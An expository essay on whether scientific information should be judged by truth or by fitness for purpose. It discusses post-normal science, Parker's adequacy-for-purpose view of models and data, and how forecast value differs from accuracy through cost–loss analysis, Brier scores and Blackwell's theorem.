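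Descriptions can differ without conflicting. An ornithologist counts a songbird's breeding pairs, an economist estimates what visitors spend to see it, and a villager knows how quiet the mornings would be without it. Nobody can translate one account into another, but all three can be true. But if one ornithologist counts 40 pairs in a wood and another counts 400 on the same morning, at least one of them is wrong, and calling both counts legitimate perspectives would not help anyone protect the birds.

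The reply is that the serious disputes are about which description should guide the decision. An economist who insists on putting everything in dollars has made a choice about what matters, and Funtowicz and Ravetz are right that no measurement could justify that choice. Their point is a more interesting version of the claim that facts do not settle policy. It also supports the weak reading, because it implies that people should look for several true descriptions rather than settle for one.

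### Theories that work without being true

The philosophers of science Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) make a more radical case without relying on post-normal science. In *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, they argue that a good theory need not be true, or even empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if most of what it predicts about observable things is correct. They ask why philosophers who doubt that science can reach the truth about atoms or genes have usually still required empirical adequacy.

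One argument for setting truth aside starts from the idea that people accept a theory for some purpose. Somebody who needs to cut bread is better off with a bread knife than a Swiss Army knife, which costs more and cuts bread less well. Likewise, a theory that gets everything right may be expensive to find and awkward to use, and a scientist who insists on one may pass over the best tool for the job.

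One such job is to help people understand how something could happen. The economist Thomas Schelling spread nickels and dimes over a checkerboard and moved a coin only if at least two-thirds of its neighbours were of the other kind, but the coins ended up in separate blocks. His model contains no people and makes no predictions about any city, yet it showed that a neighbourhood could become segregated even if its residents had only mild preferences about their neighbours.

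Science is also used to manage the world. The econometrician David Hendry recommends forecasting some parts of the economy with models that do not try to describe the real causes at work in them. Those causes change often and without warning, and his cruder models adjust quickly after a change. The models also make many false predictions about things the forecaster is not interested in.

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright accept that a theory must be "right (enough) about those facts that it needs to get right", which weakens the support these examples seem to give the strong reading. They call this requirement trivial because the facts vary from job to job, but it is the main point in the dispute about truth and quality. Hendry's models may be wrong about everything except the quantity he wants to forecast. If curing a stomach ache depends on facts about microbes, Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright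 say, scientists had better get those facts right. The harbour master likewise relied on the tide table to be right about the tides.

Their argument is also hard to apply to post-normal problems. To explain how users can trust a theory that is wrong about so much, they suggest relying on long experience of where it works, building prototypes, leaving safety margins and checking repeatedly. Hendry's models catch up because new figures keep arriving. A planner with a sea-level forecast for 2100 has no record of the same forecast succeeding in earlier centuries, and can't test it on a prototype. Only the safety margin is readily available, and to decide how large it should be, the planner needs some idea of how wrong the forecast could be.

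### Whether quality depends on truth

Another objection applies to the proposal whichever argument led to it. Calling information fit for a purpose roughly means that it would serve that purpose if people used it. That is a claim about what would happen, and it may be false.

If being unable to check a forecast were a good reason to drop truth as a standard, as the argument from untestable models holds, it would also be a good reason to drop quality. For example, a town might receive a forecast of 0.8 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 and build a wall to withstand 1 metre. The forecast would be fit for this purpose if the sea rose by up to 1 metre, and unfit if it rose by 1.4. A reviewer who cannot say how high the sea will rise therefore cannot be sure that the forecast is fit for its purpose.

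One advantage of the quality standard here is that the reviewer only has to rule out a rise of more than 1 metre, which may be much easier than establishing that the rise will be 0.8 metres. This is one reason Funtowicz and Ravetz ask whether a policy is robust. But whether the sea will rise by more than 1 metre is still a question of fact.

Fitness is partly a matter of values, because the town cannot determine by measurement whether to accept a wall that lets in water once a century. But once the town has decided, it is a question of fact whether relying on the forecast would give it the protection it chose.

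A better reply for a defender of the strong reading is that the objection shows that the reviewer's verdict must be true, but not that the information must be. The forecasters who expected a flood of two metres and announced three gave out a false number, but the verdict that it got people out of their homes was true. So the objection does not refute the strong reading as a view about the information that reaches the public. It does show that somebody must still care about truth, since the forecasters could exaggerate usefully only because they had a good idea of how high the water would rise.

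It also wouldn't help to say that the reviewer's verdict need only be fit for its own purpose. Someone would then have to judge whether the verdict would serve that purpose, and the same question would arise about that judgment. This would continue until someone claimed that something would actually happen.

The other option is to define quality by how people produce the information. Kovacic and Funtowicz come close to this when they say that scientific practices are of high quality because they are "self-aware, responsive, and open to plural viewpoints". Reviewers can look for these features now instead of waiting until 2100. But the town has no reason to want them in a forecast unless forecasts made this way tend to lead to better walls, or at least to decisions that residents can accept as fair. Fairness may be reason enough to include people, but it does not protect the town from flooding.

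The Cumbrian sheep farmers were useful because they knew the facts about their soil, and Ravetz describes a similar case. A panel of ordinary citizens in Cambridge, Massachusetts, assessed the safety of a recombinant DNA laboratory that Harvard University wanted to build. The building was infested with ants, and nobody could get rid of them without shutting all the labs. As Ravetz says, people did not need to be entomologists to see that such ants were a hazard.

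### From truth to quality, and part of the way back

Karpińska examined the change of standard in a 2018 article in English, and asked in its subtitle whether science is escaping "from truth to quality". In the much-revised Polish version, she argues that the two are hard to separate, because a researcher who tries to ensure quality is also trying to learn the truth about the thing under study. She quotes Ravetz, who admitted in 2012 that he and Funtowicz had never seriously discussed quality, and that "fitness for function" takes for granted much more than it explains. He also asked what quality could be, other than popularity, if it has nothing to do with truth.

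The worry about popularity is serious for a theory that asks everyone with a stake to help judge the science. In the InSIS text, Ravetz recalls Dr Stockmann, the hero of Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People*. Stockmann discovers that the water in his town's baths is contaminated, and the townspeople, whose income depends on the baths, turn against him. Ravetz wonders whether Stockmann was courageous or a naive egoist who thought corrupt officials would accept his wisdom. Either way, the water was contaminated, and the people with a stake in the finding took part in judging it and got it wrong.

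Karpińska also claims that post-normal science is a procedure for making political decisions that its founders called science to gain authority. As evidence, she cites a review by Anna Wesselink and Rob Hoppe of about 100 papers on post-normal science. Most of the papers discussed dialogue and participation but left out the NUSAP notation for uncertainty. This suggests that many followers took up the politics and neglected the analysis, but it is poor evidence of the founders' aims.

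In *Has Science Ever Been “Normal”?*, Varkhotov (2022) makes a different criticism. He denies that urgent decisions and high stakes are new, and says that scientists have always been involved in politics. He thinks they should still keep the ideal of standing apart from it, because they produce new practical knowledge by following questions beyond what is immediately useful. If he is right, even someone who cares only about usefulness has a reason to want researchers who aim at truth.

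Ravetz agrees, at least about research. In 2006 he still believed that a personal commitment to truth was central to its quality assurance. But Krys Markowski, a student at Leeds, had pointed out to him in the 1970s that the people in a policy dispute may not share that commitment. Ravetz therefore proposed that they should "negotiate in good faith", a standard he took from American labour law of the 1930s, which required employers to deal honestly with elected unions. He suggested an ethic of service to replace the "ethic of truth" in such disputes, but admitted that this was not straightforward either. Good faith can help people agree on how much risk to accept, but their agreement cannot settle whether a chemical causes cancer.

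The political climate had made the old slogans embarrassing, because a politician who dislikes a finding may quote two philosophers who say that science does not deliver truth. Ravetz was already trying to prevent misunderstanding by 2011. In a climate blog post, *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation. Part VII*, Curry (2011) reported that he had written an essay to clarify his views on truth. In his InSIS text, Ravetz asks whether post-normal science has "jettisoned Truth" and answers, "Not at all!" He distinguishes truth as a property of claims from truth in relationships and from personal truthfulness, and he says that truth is real but that each generation has to fight for it again.

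Kovacic and Funtowicz likewise write that post-normal science "does not reject the idea of truth" but places it within a more modest conception of knowledge. They deny that recognising several perspectives makes them relativists. They argue that idealising science does as much harm as dismissing it, because politicians who treat a hard choice as a technical puzzle for scientists to solve expose science to capture by political interests. They cite a 2025 article by Funtowicz and Ravetz in *Ecological Economics* to support the idea that the interdependence of facts and stakes helps explain why relations between science and society have become so tense.

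The later statements are convincing as a denial that the authors ever meant to help liars, and they put both men close to the moderate reading. They are less clear about what has changed. ECDC (2025), the European Union's disease-control agency, summarises a talk in which Funtowicz described the pursuit of "absolute truth" giving way to fitness for purpose. But hardly anyone on the other side was asking for absolute truth. An epidemiologist who asks whether a vaccine works, for example, wants an answer that is true in the ordinary sense. Kovacic and Funtowicz also call quality "contextual, dialogic, and negotiated", without saying which parts of it are negotiable.

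Ravetz's own examples suggest a limit to setting truth aside. In the InSIS text he asks how to tell good science by citizens from bad science by populists, and he takes the pedlars of expensive cancer "cures" as a case almost beyond dispute. These pedlars may have loyal customers and a community that vouches for them, but they are ruled out because their cures do not work. He finds it much harder to judge the PACE trial, which tested an activity treatment for chronic fatigue. Eminent researchers defended the trial, while academics and patients' groups attacked it and asked for the original data. Both sides could claim to be legitimate participants, but that did not settle whether the treatment helped, which the critics wanted the data to check.

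## What it means for a model or a dataset to be fit for a purpose

Ravetz admitted that he and Funtowicz had left "fitness for function" largely unexplained. Philosophers who study scientific models have explained much of it, although most approached the problem differently. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines what makes a model adequate for a purpose, and her definitions also apply to other tools.

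### A false model and a true claim about it

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz warned in *Science* that nobody can establish that a computer model of the natural world is true, and that a good record does not guarantee good forecasts. They thought a match with observations could partly confirm a model, but Parker considers even this a mistake. Modellers usually know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, because they have simplified things or left them out. People who believe observations have "confirmed the model" may trust all of its results, including those the simplifications have distorted.

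Parker proposes testing the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. That claim can be true even when the model is false, so people who want to stop asking whether models are true get much of what they want. But the claim itself still has to be true, as does any other judgment that something is fit for a purpose.

Truth usually matters to the purpose as well. Parker uses "purpose" to mean a goal, and most of her examples are goals such as predicting, explaining or teaching something. Even when the final goal is practical, the model normally contributes by informing people. For instance, a team led by Haasnoot built a model to help protect the Dutch part of the Rhine delta from floods and keep it supplied with fresh water. The model's task was to predict, roughly, how each possible policy would affect the water.

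A stated purpose may need clarifying before anyone can judge a model against it. The forecasters expected a flood of two metres but announced three. Their figure was adequate for getting people out of their homes but not for telling them how deep the water would be. Both judgements are consistent with Parker's definitions, which don't specify which purpose the forecasters should have had.

### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

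Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability:

- A tool is adequate for a purpose *in an instance* if and only if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A tool is adequate for a purpose *in a type of use* if and only if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether human greenhouse gas emissions caused most of the warming since 1950, and she correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give her wrong answers about other changes in the climate.

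Reliability is a stricter standard. Parker imagines forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who want to know whether a storm will raise the sea above hazardous levels at certain places within 48 hours. Their model is adequate for this type of use if they are very likely to get the right answer whenever they run it in their usual way and in normal conditions. Parker thinks a model could hardly be this reliable by luck. It probably has features that systematically help, such as a good enough representation of storm surge physics.

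How likely success must be depends partly on the stakes, so the definition leaves room for a value judgment. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, use an adequacy-for-purpose view to explain how scientific assessment can accommodate such values.

A town planning a sea wall cannot wait to learn whether its forecast was adequate in that instance, so it has to ask whether the model is reliable for that type of use. The answer depends on how broadly the town defines the type. A model may be reliable for forecasting sea levels ten years ahead but not eighty, so a good record with "sea-level forecasts" in general could mislead the town.

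A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but many purposes can be achieved to different degrees. Parker therefore defines fitness as a matter of degree. She ranks the possible achievements from the least that would be acceptable to the most desirable, and a model is fitter if it is adequate for a higher-ranked achievement. One of her examples is a model that teachers use to improve high school students' knowledge of geography.

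This approach ranks models by dependability rather than average performance. Suppose one teaching model raises every class's test score by 5 points, while another raises four classes in five by 20 points and does nothing for the rest. The second has the higher average gain, 16 points. But if "very likely" means at least nine times in ten, only the first is adequate, because the second works in only eight classes out of ten. A school that cared about the average would need a different measure, and a ranking alone isn't enough to quantify how useful a model is.

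### Target, user, method and circumstances

Parker's main point is that an adequate model has to suit the target (the part of the world it represents), the user, the method, the circumstances and the purpose all at once. A change in any one of these could make the same model inadequate, as the storm surge example shows.

| What the model has to suit | In the storm surge case | A change that could make the model inadequate |
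|---|---|---|
| Target | Sea level at certain places on the US coast | Engineers build a barrier that the model leaves out |
| User | Trained forecasters | A local official who cannot interpret the output |
| Method | The forecasters' usual procedure | They start the model from much sparser observations |
| Circumstances | Working computers and a climate like today's | A power cut |
| Purpose | Saying whether the sea will pass a hazardous level | Giving its height to the nearest centimetre |

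These requirements also affect each other. In one of Parker's examples, a simplification in a model amplifies common errors in the measurements fed into it, so its predictions are poor. The same simplification might do no harm if the starting conditions were estimated differently. Comparing the model with the world is therefore not enough to tell whether the simplification is acceptable.

On Parker's account, two people with the same purpose may need different models because they have different skills, data or computers. Quality therefore depends on more than the user and the use, the two factors Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind.

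### Accurate but useless, distorted but useful

Parker does not judge models by representational accuracy alone, meaning how closely they match their targets, because an accurate model can still fail its user. If accuracy were the only standard, the ideal model would be a complete and perfect copy. Her example of an accurate model that fails is a set of equations that describe a system very accurately but are too complicated for people to find the explanation they want. A surge model that took three days to produce a 48-hour forecast would also be useless to the Hurricane Center, however accurate it was.

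A distorted model can also serve its purpose better than a faithful one. Modellers sometimes leave out a process they know is at work, because comparing the results with and without it shows how much it contributes. Putting the process back would make the model more realistic but the comparison impossible.

Adequacy is also harder than accuracy to judge piece by piece. An evaluator can check separately how accurately a model represents rainfall, rivers and lakes, then combine the results. But a large error in one part may not make the model inadequate if another part compensates for it, or if users correct the output afterwards, as weather forecasters do with known biases.

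Haasnoot and colleagues judged the Rhine model on more than accuracy. It had to be fast, because planners had five years to explore many policies. They also praised it for being transparent and easy to adapt, which would help them work through the options with stakeholders. These are good reasons for choosing a simpler model, provided its results are accurate enough to rank the policies correctly.

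Parker does not go as far as Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright. She accepts that highly accurate models are desirable for many scientific purposes and denies only that they are always the best tool.

### Testing whether a model is adequate

The most straightforward way to test a model's reliability is to try it on a sample of the uses in question. Parker's example is a model that predicts the power output of a set of wind turbines. An evaluator can check whether its predictions are almost always accurate enough.

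One success is weak evidence that a model is adequate. If "very likely" means 95% of the time, an adequate model is only about twice as likely to pass a single trial as one that is right half the time. Ten successes in a row are about 600 times as likely from the adequate model as from that one, but only about six times as likely as from a model that is right 80% of the time, so ruling out a mediocre model takes many more trials. The choice of trials also matters. In a run of weak storms, a forecaster who always said the sea would stay below the hazardous level might have a perfect record.

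For many policy questions, nobody can run such trials. Scientists do not want to wait for a nuclear reactor to leak to find out whether their model can predict where the radioactive material will go. Climate modellers work out what would happen under several paths for greenhouse gas emissions, at most one of which will occur.

Evaluators then have to reason indirectly. They can look at how the model is built. For example, a climate model whose ocean has no currents or other internal motion cannot show how that motion will change as the planet warms. Evaluators can also test parts of the model separately, or see how well it does in similar cases. For the reactor, they might check whether the model correctly predicts how other materials spread in other places. Parker warns that success there may be weak evidence if the land around the reactor is more rugged than the test sites.

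Accuracy matters here because a model can pass its tests through errors that cancel. Suppose the model overstates how much material escapes by 25% and understates the share that reaches the nearest town by 20%. On flat land the errors cancel, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and the model passes every test. But among hills it might overstate the share by 20% instead, and its answer would then be 50% too high. The evaluators have good reason to trust the model near the reactor only if it passed the earlier tests because it correctly represents whatever controls the spread of material in both places.

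Jacquart (2016), in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, argues that finding a model adequate for one purpose does not justify extending it to another. The extension is justified by the model's resemblance to its target in the respects that matter.

Jacquart's main case comes from astronomy. The leading model of how the universe's large-scale structure formed assumes that 84% of all matter is dark matter, which no one has seen. A rival model does without dark matter by changing Newton's laws of motion. Jacquart argues that each model fits well within its own domain, and that they seem to conflict when astronomers extend them further. Astronomers cannot use past success to decide which model to trust in a new domain, because both have been successful.

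Jacquart's claim may be slightly too strong. If a rule of thumb has predicted floods in fifty valleys, people in the next valley have some reason to trust it, even if nobody knows why it works. But they are assuming that their valley is like the others in whatever makes the rule work, and that assumption is also a claim about the facts.

The Rhine study shows how evaluators combine these kinds of evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues checked whether the water-distribution part of their model could identify when, in past years, key lakes had passed the levels at which serious damage begins. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked experts and stakeholders whether the resulting fall in flood damage was plausible. The check against past lake levels is the stronger evidence, because people who share a mistaken belief will find a mistaken result plausible. Parker observes that the team answered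 "yes" to a series of such questions and concluded that the model was fit for its purpose, but did not explain why those answers were enough.

### Four objections

Parker considers the objection that adequacy is too hard to establish to be a useful standard. The philosopher Joel Katzav has argued this about climate models, since no one can show that they will predict distant changes to within a given margin. He would judge them by whether they reveal "real possibilities", roughly, outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. When evaluators cannot tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, they can look for a less demanding purpose that still interests them. If they find none, she attributes this to the unfortunate limits of their knowledge rather than to a flaw in the standard.

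That defends the definition well, but it may not help the person who has to decide. Funtowicz and Ravetz's forecast of between 0 and 10 °C of warming might be adequate for showing what is possible, but they rightly called it close to useless. A town that needs to know how high to build its wall cannot always replace that question with an easier one.

Another objection is that the view is too narrow, because scientists sometimes just want an accurate picture of something. Parker answers that accurate representation can itself be a purpose. She adds that evaluators may first study how accurate a model is, without a particular use in mind, so that they can later judge what it is good for. The reply works, but it makes the disagreement smaller, because someone who has always judged models by their accuracy can now describe this as judging their adequacy for accurate representation.

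The view also seems to make a model responsible for its user's carelessness, since even an excellent model can give bad results when used carelessly. Parker replies that the model is inadequate only for that kind of use, and may be adequate for many others. Scientists often want to know whether a model will work with the imperfect methods they have. If it will not, they can improve the methods instead of the model.

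The last objection is that the view makes speed and ease of use look as important as accuracy. The critic says that practical limits will disappear as computers improve, and then only accuracy will matter. Parker replies that some limits, such as how much complexity a person can understand, may never disappear, and that scientists need a standard for the work they do today. A model that is too slow or too hard to use can keep them from achieving their purpose as surely as an inaccurate one can. She is right about that, but forecasters know at once when a model is too slow, whereas they may rely on an inaccurate one for years without realizing it.

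### Data that misrepresent and still serve

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that data, like models, are made by people, and that scientists should judge them by their adequacy for particular purposes. People often assume that data simply reflect the world, even when they know that models do not. Bokulich and Parker's term "data model" covers data that someone has processed, for example by correcting or averaging them.

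Their simplest example is a rain gauge that reads 35 millimetres. Wind has kept some of the rain out, so the figure is too low. A meteorologist who corrects for the wind gets 41 millimetres, which may be slightly too high. She can still use the first figure to show that more than 10 millimetres fell and the second to show that less than 100 did. A colleague who already knew the true rainfall could even use the gauge's error to estimate the wind speed.

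Suppose the meteorologist then adds up a year's readings and gets a total that is 8% off. The data are adequate in that instance if she needs to be within 10%, but not if she needs to be within 5%. With good wind records and a reliable equation for the loss, though, she could correct the readings and meet the stricter limit. Bokulich and Parker therefore add another sense in which data can be adequate, which is that a user has the resources to achieve her purpose with them in some coherent way.

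Inaccurate dates can also be useful. To find out whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, a scientist may want to know whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. A dating method that misdates both events by several million years will still show whether they did, as long as it is precise and shifts both dates by the same amount.

In these cases the data misrepresent the world, but the user can still use them because she knows something true about the error. The meteorologist knows that wind makes the gauge read low, and the scientist knows that both dates are off by the same amount. If either were wrong about this, she could be misled without noticing.

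Bokulich and Parker also describe how Marcott and colleagues reconstructed global temperatures over the past 11,300 years from records at 73 sites to find out how unusual recent temperatures are. The records were too coarse to show short warm spells, which would make recent temperatures look more unusual than they are. To estimate the size of this effect, the team ran their method on artificial data containing rapid swings and measured how much of the variation it lost. After allowing for this loss, they concluded that recent temperatures were warmer than those of about 72% of the period, rather than 82%. They knew to look for this error because of their purpose, and correcting it brought the answer closer to the truth.

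### When the makers do not know the users

Data are often useful for purposes other than the one they were collected for. NASA's Curiosity rover carried gyroscopes and accelerometers to keep it upright on the rough ground of Mars. Geoscientists later used the readings to measure small changes in gravity as the rover climbed Mount Sharp, which stands inside a crater. They inferred that the rock beneath was too light and porous ever to have lain under five kilometres of sediment, so the crater had probably never been filled to the mountain's full height.

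The engineers who designed the navigation system could hardly have judged whether their data were fit for that use. Wallis addresses this kind of problem in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (2026), which challenges Bokulich and Parker. Wallis argues that adequacy-for-purpose may no longer be a good tool for evaluating data when the people who use them are not the people who generated them. Wallis's example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data on communities of microbes.

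Researchers often identify the bacteria in a sample by sequencing a single gene that all bacteria carry in slightly different versions. Software then turns the sequences into a table showing how common each kind is, and different programs produce different tables. Suppose a laboratory discards very rare sequences because most of them are likely to be errors. Its table could be good for comparing the common bacteria in two groups of patients, but it would mislead someone who later searched it for a rare species. When the laboratory publishes the table, it therefore cannot say whether the data are adequate without knowing how people will use them.

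Bokulich and Parker recommend that a dataset carry a record of its original purpose and of every later change, because people who collect data for one purpose guard against some errors and tolerate others. They cite a study in which ecologists who reuse other people's data said they relied on such information. Someone looking for rare bacteria could learn from this record that the data might not suit their purpose, but the laboratory could not use it to decide which sequences to keep.

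Wallis's challenge weakens adequacy more as a guide than as a definition of quality. The table either will or will not serve the later researcher, whether or not the laboratory can foresee that use. But the laboratory needs a standard it can apply now, and the obvious one is accuracy, together with a clear account of the errors that remain.

Science for policy often passes through several hands in this way. The EPA's farm figures, for example, were more informative before Nordhaus averaged them.

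### "Best available" tools in environmental science

In *An adequacy‐for‐purpose perspective for the environmental sciences*, Parker, Carey and colleagues have since proposed the idea to working environmental scientists as a way to judge their field's growing range of datasets, methods and models. They consider a tool good if it will allow its users to achieve their aims, given their knowledge, expertise and practical resources. They illustrate the approach with forecasts for lakes and reservoirs.

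Parker and colleagues think this would discourage researchers and managers from using the "best available" dataset or model for a purpose it does not suit, and help them see the value of tools that are not state of the art. For example, the best global temperature dataset may be too coarse to give useful information about one small lake. A reservoir manager who has to decide by Friday how deep to draw water from may do better with a simple model she can run herself than with an advanced one that needs a specialist and a week of computing.

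The proposal requires more of the manager than the old "best available" rule, which let her simply use the tool that experts ranked highest. To judge adequacy, she has to state what she needs to know and how large an error would change her decision, then check the simple model against measurements from her own reservoir.

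## When a more accurate forecast is less useful

The reservoir manager may have good reason to prefer the less accurate of two forecasts even when both are equally easy to use. After nearly twenty years of building business models, Weil argued in *What is an Adequate Model?* (1983) that some decisions need more accuracy than others. For a yes-or-no event, such as frost tonight, simple mathematics shows how a more accurate forecast can be less useful.

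### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Allan Murphy, a pioneer in checking weather forecasts against observations, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, it has quality if it matches what people later observe, and it has value if it benefits people who use it to make decisions. Murphy's "quality" is close to accuracy, while the quality that Funtowicz and Ravetz wrote about is closer to his "value".

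The forecasters who expected a two-metre flood and announced a three-metre one gave a forecast that was inconsistent with their judgement and probably inaccurate, but valuable to the people who left. Murphy thought such inconsistency usually does harm. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes his statement that ignoring uncertainty generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

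He also reported that a forecast's value does not rise in proportion to its quality. He warned that a better-scoring forecast may even be worth less to its users "unless the multifaceted nature of quality is respected".

### When it pays to protect

In the cost–loss model, a decision-maker can pay a cost C to protect herself, or do nothing and lose L if the event happens. Protection costs C either way. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. She should therefore protect when C is less than pL, which is the same as

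p > C/L.

If having road crews ready costs a city $4,000, and the city would otherwise lose $1 million in a snowstorm, it should call them out whenever the chance of snow is above 0.4%. David Richardson and Tim Palmer worked with this model in the late 1990s at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Richardson recalls in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that the centre had begun to issue a range of possible forecasts instead of one, and users did not know how to get a yes-or-no answer from it.

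Many other choices have the same structure. Benjamin Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She loses 4 if it rains and she has no umbrella, 1 if it rains and she has one, and 2 if she carries it on a dry day. She loses at least 1 whenever it rains, so leaving the umbrella at home by mistake adds 3 to her loss, and taking it by mistake adds 2. She should take it when the probability of rain, p, is above 2/5, because 3p is then greater than 2(1 − p).

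Alice's decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 40%. She acts the same way on 45% as on 95%, though one may be far more accurate than the other, but a change from 39% to 41% changes what she does.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose two forecasters each give a probability of frost for the same 1,000 nights, 100 of which have frost. One grower keeps orchids outdoors, worth $100 a tray, and another keeps lettuces, worth $4 a tray. Either can pay $1 in labour to bring a tray inside for the night. Frost kills any plants left outside, and the growers replace them.

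| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast | 50% on 180 nights (90 frosts) | 20% on 500 nights (100 frosts) |
| Lower forecast | about 1.2% on 820 nights (10 frosts) | 0% on 500 nights (no frosts) |
| Brier score | 0.055 | 0.080 |
| Orchid grower pays | $1,000 | $500 |
| Lettuce grower pays | $220 | $400 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often frost occurs. When A says 50%, frost comes half the time, and when B says 20%, it comes one time in five. Calibration alone takes little skill, since someone who knew only that frost comes on 10% of nights could say 10% every night and be perfectly calibrated.

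The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster separates the frosty nights from the others. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with frost counted as 1 and no frost as 0, so lower is better. B's gap is 0.8 on 100 nights and 0.2 on 400 nights, so B's score is (100 × 0.64 + 400 × 0.04) / 1,000 = 0.080. A scores 0.055, and the person who always says 10% scores 0.090.

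Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, describe the standard way of splitting this score into calibration error and refinement. Calibration error is zero for both A and B, so A's advantage is entirely in refinement, which is low when a forecaster sorts the nights into groups where frost almost always or almost never comes.

The orchid grower should bring her plants in whenever the chance of frost is above 1%. Both of A's forecasts are above that, so with A she pays for labour every night, $1,000 in all. With B she can leave the orchids out on 500 nights without losing any. The lettuce grower's threshold is 25%. With A he brings the lettuces in on 180 nights and loses ten trays on the others, which costs him $180 in labour and $40 in lettuces. B's forecasts never go above 20%, so with B he never brings the lettuces in and loses 100 trays, worth $400.

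Richardson measures a forecast's value by how much it saves a user who would otherwise know only the climate. On that measure, forecast A is worth nothing to the orchid grower, who would have brought her plants in every night anyway, and forecast B is worth nothing to the lettuce grower, who would have left his out every night.

When the loss is near 32 times the cost of protection, a user of A protects on 180 nights and suffers ten losses, while a user of B protects on 500 nights and suffers none. Their totals are equal when 10L = 320C, so the ranking changes at L = 32C. Above that ratio, B is the better forecaster for the user, even though A's Brier score is much better.

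### What the Brier score averages

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Some natural measures fail this test. Levinstein imagines that one ball will be drawn at random from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. A sensible forecaster gives each colour a probability of 1/3. If the score is the total gap between forecasts and outcomes, with lower scores being better, she gets 4/3, while someone who absurdly gives every colour a probability of 0 gets 1. If the gaps are squared, as in the Brier score, the totals become 2/3 and 1, so the sensible forecaster does better.

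In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish showed that a proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is in effect a weighted average over cost–loss decision problems. The choice of rule determines how much weight each value of C/L gets.

The Brier score gives every value of C/L the same weight. To see why, suppose L is 1 for everyone and users' costs, C, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. All users receive the same forecast p, and those with C below p protect themselves.

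- If the event does not happen, each of them has wasted C. Averaged over all users, the waste is ∫₀ᵖ C dC = p²/2.
- If the event happens, the others each lose 1 when they could have paid C. Averaged over all users, this comes to ∫ₚ¹ (1 − C) dC = (1 − p)²/2.

Doubling these gives p² and (1 − p)², which are the penalties in the Brier score. The score is therefore twice what these users lose on average because they lack perfect foresight. They lose an average of 0.027 a night with A and 0.040 with B.

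This explains how A can have the better Brier score and still be the wrong choice for the orchid grower. B is better only for users whose C/L is below 1/32, which is the bottom 3% of the range. The score also counts all losses as equally large, although people with a very low C/L often have the most to lose. Even so, a score would have to weight values below 1/32 about 133 times as heavily as the rest for B to come out ahead.

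Levinstein holds that the right weights depend on which decisions someone expects to face and how much is at stake in each. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. That suits a homeowner considering fire insurance, who would pay much more for a policy if she thought the chance of a fire was 1% rather than 0.01%. The Brier score penalizes confusing the two very little. If the true chance is 0.01%, a forecast of 1% worsens the expected score by about 0.0001, about as much as a forecast of 51% for a fair coin.

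The choice of weights also matters to weather services. According to Richardson, running a weather model more than 30 to 50 times for each forecast does little to improve the Brier skill score, which compares the forecast's Brier score with that of the climate average. But users with a low C/L can gain much from many more runs. A centre that looked only at the skill score could conclude that extra runs were a waste of money, even though they would benefit the people most exposed to severe weather.

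Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss against C/L, in what they call a Murphy diagram, instead of relying on one score. The curves for A and B would cross at 1/32 and meet again at 1/2. When C/L is above 1/2, neither forecaster ever gives anyone a reason to protect.

B is useful to the orchid grower because it is better than A at picking out nights with no frost, which is the kind of accuracy the grower needs. The Brier score combines this kind of accuracy with others that matter more to other people.

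### When one source is better for everyone

Some forecasts are better than others whatever the user's costs. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* compares the centre's ensemble, a set of many runs of its weather model, with its single high-resolution forecast. The ensemble had greater value at every cost-loss ratio (C/L).

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows when a more accurate forecast can be less useful. One source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if and only if the second is a noisier version of the first, meaning that someone could produce the second from the first by adding random errors, without knowing anything more about the truth.

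Suppose a newspaper prints A's forecasts, but on one night in ten, chosen at random, it prints 50% in place of 1.2% or the reverse. Of 1,000 nights, about 244 will have a printed forecast of 50%. Frost will occur on 82 of them, so the actual chance of frost is 34%. The other 756 nights will have a printed forecast of 1.2%, and frost will occur on 18 of them, a chance of 2.4%. A lettuce grower who knows about the misprints will pay $316 instead of $220. The orchid grower will pay $1,000 either way, and nobody will be better off using the newspaper than using A's forecasts directly.

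One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Anyone who has A's original forecasts could add the misprints herself with a random number generator, so she can do at least as well as any reader of the newspaper. The harder half is that one source is at least as good as another for everyone only if the second could be produced from the first in this way. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for cases with two possible states of the world, such as frost and no frost, but did not know whether it held for more. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof and credited Sherman and Stein with proving it for experiments with finitely many outcomes.

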